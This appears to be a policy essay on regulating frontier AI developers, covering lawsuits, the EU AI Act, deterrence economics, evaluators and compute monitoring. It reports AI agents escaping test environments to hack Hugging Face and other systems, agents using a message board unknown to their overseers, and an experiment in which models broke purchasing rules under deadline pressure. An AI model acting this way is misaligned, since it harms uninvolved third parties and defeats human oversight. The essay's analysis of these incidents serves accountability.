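Alabama followed with a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Its 16 requests go much further than any report under SB 53. OpenAI must identify everyone involved in the test and every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of its model testing. It must also hand over documents on other intrusions by its agents and enough evidence to establish what harm the July intrusion did. Alabama's general consumer protection law thus gave the state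 more power to investigate a frontier developer than California's specialised AI law gives the office that receives incident reports.

Winning a case under such a law is harder. Consumer-protection statutes mainly prohibit deceptive or unfair conduct towards customers, and OpenAI was not selling anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. Alabama may therefore need to connect the intrusion to something OpenAI told its customers, such as how carefully it tests its models.

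California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, lacking proper safeguards and endangering public and private computer systems. Stonewalling may be the easiest accusation to prove, because a company can have a duty to answer investigators even if the conduct under investigation was lawful.

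Consumer law fits chatbots much better. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general began investigating how OpenAI treats its users. New York's subpoena demanded records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, health data, and its treatment of children and older people (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). ChatGPT's users are plainly consumers, OpenAI advertises to them, and families can point to a particular person who was harmed. By October, eight attorneys general had sued over OpenAI's safety claims. They did not need a law on AI, because a false claim about a chatbot can break the same rules as a false claim about any other product.

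The people most exposed to an escaped agent may never have bought anything from its developer, so a law that protects customers covers them only indirectly.

### The European research exemption

The EU's AI Act had required developers to report serious incidents since August 2025, and OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the Commission's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that it is doubtful the Act's wording obliged it to. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights rules, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might apply here, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added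 rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Neither document binds the courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

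The intrusions could fall entirely outside the Act under a separate exemption for research, testing and development of models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The argument for applying the exemption is that the companies were running internal tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly involved. The companies had also tried to keep the tests closed, and "real-world testing" most naturally describes a trial that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have argued along these lines that the Act does not cover the tests.

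Opponents reply that an agent attacking real companies has left the laboratory, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, just before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, and that a report on it would then have to cover the unreleased model too.

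*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the intrusions could also count as a failure of the risk assessment that the Act requires, even though they happened during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model that the company also sells in the EU, because the duty to assess its risks then clearly applies. It is weaker for a research model that never goes on sale, unless the Commission can establish that internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

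The Commission has moved slowly towards a decision. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The AI Office asked developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

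Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption covers agents that escape.

### Which gaps a legislature could close

Legislators could fix the reporting laws fairly easily. A California executive order has already asked officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover loss of control over an AI system. LawAI suggests making developers report events that anyone can recognise, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not they cause harm. The duty should also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the research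 model behind the Hugging Face intrusion exceeded SB 53's compute threshold.

LawAI would also let the state office that receives the reports demand records and testimony, which would give it powers more like Alabama's. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on it. In Europe, the AI Office could clarify the definition of a serious incident by amending its guidelines, though only a change to the AI Act would bind the courts.

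The research exemption is harder to change because legislators included it deliberately, to let developers experiment before they sell anything. Removing it could also discourage tests that reveal dangers. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop its hacking evaluations, yet the AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models by attacking their safeguards. A legislature could let developers choose their tests but set standards for containing those tests. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. The standards would also have to cover outside testing firms, since the test environments of one such firm, Irregular, were involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents.

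The gap in criminal law is harder to close. Rewording offences that require intent would not help when nobody intended the harm, so a legislature would have to decide that carelessness with a powerful agent deserves punishment. Civil law has a different limit. Even if legislators make it easier for victims to win, they cannot make a company sue a partner it depends on.

Reporting laws also depend on developers noticing what their models have done. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so even under a much broader definition of "incident", the period for reporting Anthropic's April intrusion would not have begun until late July. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

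## Whether penalties change the conduct of rich companies

Even if a clear rule covered a developer's conduct and regulators caught every breach, the developer might still find it cheaper to pay the penalty. Under Becker's deterrence condition, a company complies only when compliance costs less than the expected penalty, or C < p × f, where C is the cost of compliance, p is the probability of being penalized and f is the size of the penalty. A frontier developer's compliance cost can be very large, because a safety rule may require it to hold back a finished model while its rivals release theirs.

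### A worked example

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion has finished a model, and the law requires tests that would delay the release at a cost of $5 billion. If the developer skips the tests, it faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, which is 3 percent of its turnover, as under the EU's AI Act. Skipping them saves $3.5 billion even if the regulator is certain to catch the developer.

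Now suppose the company could also lose a market worth $12 billion to it if it commits a breach. Its total loss would be $13.5 billion. With a 50 percent chance of that loss, the expected penalty is $6.75 billion, so the company runs the tests. It would run them at any chance above 37 percent.

This assumes that a company that is fined also loses the market. Closing a market is much more drastic than fining a company, so a regulator may be less willing to do it. If the company expects a 50 percent chance of the fine but only a 10 percent chance of losing the market, the expected penalty falls to $1.95 billion and the company skips the tests.

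| Sanction | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, certain | $0.001 billion | Skip the tests |
| $1.5 billion fine, certain | $1.5 billion | Skip the tests |
| 50% chance of the $1.5 billion fine, 10% chance of losing the market | $1.95 billion | Skip the tests |
| 50% chance of both together | $6.75 billion | Run the tests |

California's cap of $1 million per violation is one five-thousandth of the cost of the delay. A fine that size may still be enough to make companies comply with much of SB 53, since publishing a safety framework costs a large company very little. But if a developer's own framework required it to postpone a release, the fine would hardly deter it from releasing anyway.

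### Real figures

The turnover in the example is close to Anthropic's. The company published its accounts in the autumn of 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of the year and $16.956 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion, and 3 percent of that is $1.5 billion.

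A few months' delay could also plausibly cost $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the lack of a new model had kept revenue flat, the company would have lost that much in sales, but less in profit, because it would have needed less computing power.

Anthropic could easily pay $1.5 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In the third quarter, it recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

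The largest fine the EU could impose on Anthropic in 2026 is much smaller, because the AI Act bases the 3 percent on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $2.5 billion. If its fourth-quarter revenue was between that of the third quarter and that of the first quarter of 2026, its 2025 revenue was between $3.9 billion and $7.3 billion. The maximum fine would then be between about $120 million and $220 million, or roughly a day of Anthropic's recent revenue. Legislators use percentages of turnover so that fines keep pace with a company's size, but the previous year's turnover is a poor measure of Anthropic's size because its third-quarter revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

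Some rules would cost Anthropic a great deal even without a delay. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, the company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. If a law required Anthropic to find and drop all of those customers, the lost sales would exceed even the $1.5 billion fine.

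### Studies of corporate crime

Becker's condition assumes that companies calculate costs and probabilities correctly, but real companies may not. The broadest evidence on real companies comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It sorted the attempts into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these.

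Schell-Busey and colleagues found that regulatory policy was the only single approach that significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Combinations of approaches worked more consistently, on both companies and individuals. The researchers conclude that regular inspections that involve some cooperation with the industry, or some education for it, may make a substantial difference. They found no significant effect of punishment alone, but the available studies may have been unable to detect a small or variable effect.

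The evidence is not very strong. The criminologist John Braithwaite called the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues diligent but noted the limits of the studies behind most of its tests (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016). An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that assesses research for policymakers, gives the review a confidence rating of "Low".

The review favours Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", in which officials start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures if it fails. The EU's AI Office plans to enforce the AI Act in much the same way. But inspections work best when inspectors know what a breach looks like. A factory inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, whereas an AI inspector may have to judge whether a new kind of test was good enough. The review supports giving AI regulators inspectors as well as the power to fine, but we can't predict from it how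 much those inspectors would achieve.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can even make matters worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about $380.

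Late arrivals by parents roughly doubled at the six centres that introduced a fine, from an average of 8 a week at each centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. At the four centres without a fine, the average stayed at 9 or 10. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness stayed high, averaging almost 19 late arrivals a week.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would do something serious, such as expel the child. Afterwards, parents had reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The researchers add that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

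A later study, *Is a Fine Still a Price?* by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, did not find the same effect. It described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked how they would behave, and fines reduced the lateness they expected of themselves. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the original study's sample was also small, at ten centres in one city.

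A low statutory maximum could inform a developer in the same way. A company that does not know how a state would react to a broken safety promise may be cautious, and may become less so when it reads that the maximum penalty is $1 million. The comparison is loose because a developer's lawyers can estimate its risks in advance, and because victims, other regulators and prosecutors can still pursue it under other laws. The comparison applies best to minor duties that a company had been meeting out of habit or a sense of obligation.

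### Past fines on technology companies

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle accusations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had broken a 2012 order on its users' privacy. The fine was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the maximum rate for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Facebook's share price rose on the day the news broke, presumably because investors had expected something worse. Its revenue grew from $56 billion in 2018 to $86 billion in 2020.

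The settlement also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board, pay for outside assessments, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify that it was complying. A false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left the company's business model intact. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well, which Meta denied. The $5 billion fine did not end the company's disputes with the regulator, though nobody knows how it would have behaved without the fine.

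In Europe, much smaller fines have been followed by clearer changes. In April 2025 the European Commission imposed the first fines under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. It fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between a paid subscription and advertising based on their personal data. Each fine was about 0.15 percent of the company's annual turnover.

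Both companies disputed the decisions but changed their products. Apple rewrote its terms for app developers that June, and in December Meta agreed to offer European users a version with less personalised advertising. The Commission could have added penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the breach continued. For Apple that would have been about $50 million a day, so the daily penalties could have exceeded the original fine within two weeks.

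Daily penalties suit a breach that continues until the company stops it. They could work well against a developer that refuses to give the AI Office documents. They would do much less against a developer that skipped a test before releasing a model, since by the time officials found out, the model would already be released and other people might have copied the weights.

### What wealth buys

A rich company can afford to fight a fine for years. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion. A court annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct. Google spent seven years appealing a €2.42 billion fine from 2017 and lost.

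Companies that appeal European Commission fines save little by delaying payment, because the Commission requires them to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. They benefit from the chance of winning. A one-in-four chance of overturning a $1.5 billion fine would be worth $375 million to a company, far more than it would normally pay its lawyers. Long appeals also make fines less of a deterrent to other companies. A judgment in 2033 on a model released in 2026 would come too late to guide most of the decisions it was meant to influence.

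Insurance can pay for some of this, particularly legal costs and settlements. It is less useful against punishment. California, for example, does not let companies insure themselves against punitive damages or their own wilful acts. The worst losses may also be uninsurable, as Anthropic warned its investors.

A company can also relocate. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas in protest at a state law on transgender pupils. But developers would find it much harder to move their researchers and data centres than their registered address, and they would have to give up their European customers to avoid the AI Act.

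Companies' ability to leave a market limits what any single government can achieve. A company can comply at a cost of C, break the law and face an expected loss of p × (f + M), where M is what the market is worth to it, or leave and lose M. If complying means a delay that costs $5 billion and the market is worth $12 billion, the company loses less by complying than by leaving. If the market is worth only $4 billion, the company would rather leave than comply, however large the fine. The EU, the United States and China can therefore demand more than smaller countries can, unless the smaller countries act together.

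A company can benefit from threatening to leave a market even if it would prefer to stay. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a bill that would make it pay publishers, and lifted the block about a week later when the government agreed to amend the bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Companies can also withhold a single product, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to release its new image-reading models in the EU because it considered the rules there too unpredictable.

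Rich companies can also buy political influence over which rules governments adopt. But wealth helps deterrence in one way, because a rich company is less likely than a poor one to be judgment-proof. All but the largest penalties can at least be collected.

### What a rich company can lose

Companies with valuable businesses have more to lose than a fine. When Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Losing one medium-sized market for a month was enough to get those changes, though they were a small concession compared with delaying a model.

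Losing one of its five largest customers could cost Anthropic more in sales than the $1.5 billion fine. Those five provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Dina, which averages about $1.7 billion each. Customers can also leave quickly. Usage-based sales supplied 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, points out that much of Anthropic's revenue has no long-term commitment behind it.

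Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. It has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it to compute and infrastructure, and Franzen notes that some contracts require payment even for unused capacity. Anthropic would still owe most of this money if a government closed a market to it, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with regulators. The commitments also make delay more expensive, because a delayed model earns nothing while the payments continue. Large commitments therefore raise both sides of the deterrence condition.

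A stock-market listing puts further pressure on a company. People familiar with Anthropic's planned listing expected it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At that size, a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $15 billion to $20 billion, at least ten times the fine in the example. Listed companies must also tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if they were misled. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its filing that in October the FTC had demanded information about consumer protection, privacy and product safety.

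At Anthropic, however, shareholders would have limited power to act on their concerns. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust will choose most of the board. Investors also do not always punish a company for breaking the law. Facebook's share price rose on the news of its record fine.

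The damage a scandal does to a company's reputation seems to depend on who was hurt. In 2008 the economist Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues estimated that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. An earlier study Karpoff co-wrote found no comparable loss when companies broke environmental laws. Customers may stay with a company that has polluted someone else's river, whereas investors avoid companies that have cheated investors. This weakens deterrence in AI, because the victims of an escaped agent or an AI-assisted attack may have no dealings with the developer. Harm to chatbot users is more likely to drive customers away.

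A company whose value depends on its leaders and researchers can also lose them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks Anthropic described to investors include damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew it. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Staff pressure can change a company's decisions faster than a court can, but it depends on what the staff care about at the time.

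### Who feels the penalty when agents do the work

A fine changes a company's conduct through its effect on people. Shareholders lose money, executives worry about their bonuses and reputations, and managers tell employees to be more careful. If AI agents do more of a company's work, each decision will involve fewer people who worry about the penalty, and the agents themselves have no salary to lose and cannot go to prison.

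Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that regulators hold people responsible on the assumption that they know and can control the risks of their work. British financial regulation makes this explicit by assigning responsibilities to named senior managers. If an AI agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal, the manager may know too little about what it is doing to prevent a breach. The threat of a penalty can still influence how the manager selects, instructs and supervises the agent.

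*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested how agents respond to rules and penalties. Twelve language models each played a purchasing assistant who had to recommend a supplier of printer toner to an imaginary company. Ten were open-weight, and the other two were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. A state environmental rule for purchases over $1,000 favoured suppliers with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The researchers also told the assistant that budgets were tight.

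The study varied the wording of the rule and the information about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. Across these basic conditions, individual models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. The developers' descriptions of how they had trained the models did not predict which ones would comply.

When the rule was a plain command with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Several other models hardly changed. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

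This is roughly what Becker's condition predicts once an agent starts to compare costs. Obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues treat "unlikely" as a 20 percent chance, which makes the expected penalty $480, and "likely" as 80 percent, which makes it $5,760. Becker's condition does not explain why the models obeyed when nobody had mentioned a penalty. The researchers compare their results to the day-care experiment, where a small fine also seemed to turn an obligation into a price. But their small fine always came with a low chance of an audit, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the fine's size from that of weak enforcement.

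Pressure from inside the company had a larger effect. In these tests, the researchers mentioned the rule without phrasing it as a command. When a manager had given the assistant general permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance to between 0 and 4 percent for five of the models, regardless of the fine.

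Deadlines were the most effective way to get the models to break the rule. When the fine was small, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less. The researchers then told the models to obey all laws regardless of what a user asked. With that instruction, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time despite the deadline, but no other model with reported figures complied more than 45 percent of the time.

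The experiment involved one small simulated purchase, and the models were mostly smaller and older than the best ones that frontier developers now use, so it does not show that an agent inside OpenAI or Anthropic would skip a safety test to meet a launch date. The result still gives a company reason to check how its agents behave under such pressure before relying on them to follow the law.

The models usually broke the rule openly. In 96 percent of about 6,700 violations, the assistant mentioned the rule in its explanation and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. It often corrected itself when a user asked it to double-check. A supervisor with time to read the explanations could therefore have caught most of the violations.

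Compliance also rose when the researchers told the assistant that another company had received a fine. Under weak enforcement, Grok's compliance went from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12 to 80 percent. A regulator might influence some agents by publicising its fines, but the company decides what its agents are told, and it could leave out news of the fines and mention the deadline instead.

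## Whether breaches can be detected, and how much surveillance that takes

A company has little reason to fear a fine if it expects nobody to notice the breach. The company itself may also miss a problem, as Anthropic did for about three months after its agents' first intrusion in April 2026. To find what companies miss or hide, governments can demand reports, protect whistleblowers, send in auditors, track chips, inspect data centres and, at the extreme, monitor individual researchers. The milder methods rely heavily on companies to report honestly, and reducing that reliance means putting more people under observation.

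### Company reports

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed.

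An official could check whether Anthropic published the report on time and whether its claims are consistent. To check whether "very unlikely" is right, the official would need the underlying test results and activity logs, which Anthropic holds. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A regulator can prove that a developer reported a false figure for its training compute, but would find it much harder to punish an over-optimistic opinion about risk.

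Companies also cannot report problems they have not noticed. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap in time for its previous report, and it now lowered its assessment of its protection against chemical and biological misuse for the earlier period.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can correct a misleading report if they are willing to take the risk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns openly. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report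 illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

California's SB 53 closes part of that gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company. But the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an engineer on another team, who may be the first to see a problem. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US senators introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025.

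Governments could also pay whistleblowers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The size of such rewards depends on the size of the fines. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year, while 10 percent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million.

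A whistleblower can expose a project that no inspector knew to look for, but a lack of reports from staff is only weak evidence that a developer is complying. The OpenAI managers who dealt with the crash in July 2026 did not know about the agents' message board, so they could not have reported it. As agents take over more of the work, fewer employees will see what happens.

### Outside evaluators

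METR has worked with several levels of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

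METR's review of the August report shows how little an invited outsider may be able to confirm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence they read, but not whether that evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

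Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody could have discovered from the public report alone.

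By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

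METR's evaluators had closer access when they reviewed another part of the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

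*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank cannot send away the supervisors who work inside it, though Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to them. Nuclear plants cannot send away their inspectors either. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

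A regulator could test the product as any customer would, without the company's cooperation, but it would learn much less that way. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. A developer can also exploit the wording of a rule. Suppose the law requires a medical model to answer at least 75 percent of questions correctly for both children and adults. One model scores 100 percent for children and 60 percent for adults, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each question to one of them at random averages 80 percent for both groups and passes.

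Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove a general result behind this example. A regulator that sees only outputs can exclude every rule-breaking company and admit every compliant one only if no mixture of failing models can pass. Checklists of several requirements usually violate that condition. The regulator can tighten the rule until no mixture passes, but will then reject some models that deserved to pass.

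Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Trade secrets will limit what evaluators can publish. An official inspector with legal powers could see everything and keep it confidential, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

### Why governments would watch computing power

Auditors can examine only the developers they know about. Most proposals for finding the others involve looking for compute, because chips are easier to count than algorithms and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Belfield calculated in 2024 that if trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

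The AI chip supply chain also has fewer companies to watch than the nuclear industry. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, and between one and three for many steps in making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide monitoring compute into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that declared chips are not used for anything forbidden. They think the first and third are technically feasible today, because a government could as a last resort halt chip production or cut a data centre's power. Finding undeclared chips is the hardest task, and it becomes harder as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

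### Sales records, cloud customers and smuggling

The owners of most frontier AI chips are already known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A million chips would fill 100 data centres of 10 megawatts each.

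Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres covers 15 percent of the chips, though Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

Sales records also miss people who rent chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who train large models that could help hackers. Officials would then know who had rented the chips and for how long. To learn exactly what the customer was doing, the cloud company would have to look at the work itself.

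When chips are smuggled, the records of where they went are false. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and the authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. A month earlier, the department had charged four people in a case involving 400 older Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that an intermediary in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

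These cases give only a minimum, because prosecutors can count only what they find. Even so, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100 chips at the price used in MIRI's draft treaty, about $31,000 each. Together, those chips could complete the largest training run the draft allows in just over two days.

### Checking where chips are

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with a key built into its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away.

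Nvidia disclosed in December 2025 that it had built software that checks a chip's location, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for export-controlled chips. These checks do not reveal what a chip is computing, so they intrude very little on its owner. If a chip stops responding, officials learn only that they should look for it. The checks do not cover older chips that lack the necessary security features.

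### Inspecting data centres

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to find out what chips had been training without watching them constantly. The scheme has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
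3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that each one matches a declared run. They also repeat small parts of the training to make sure that the records are genuine.

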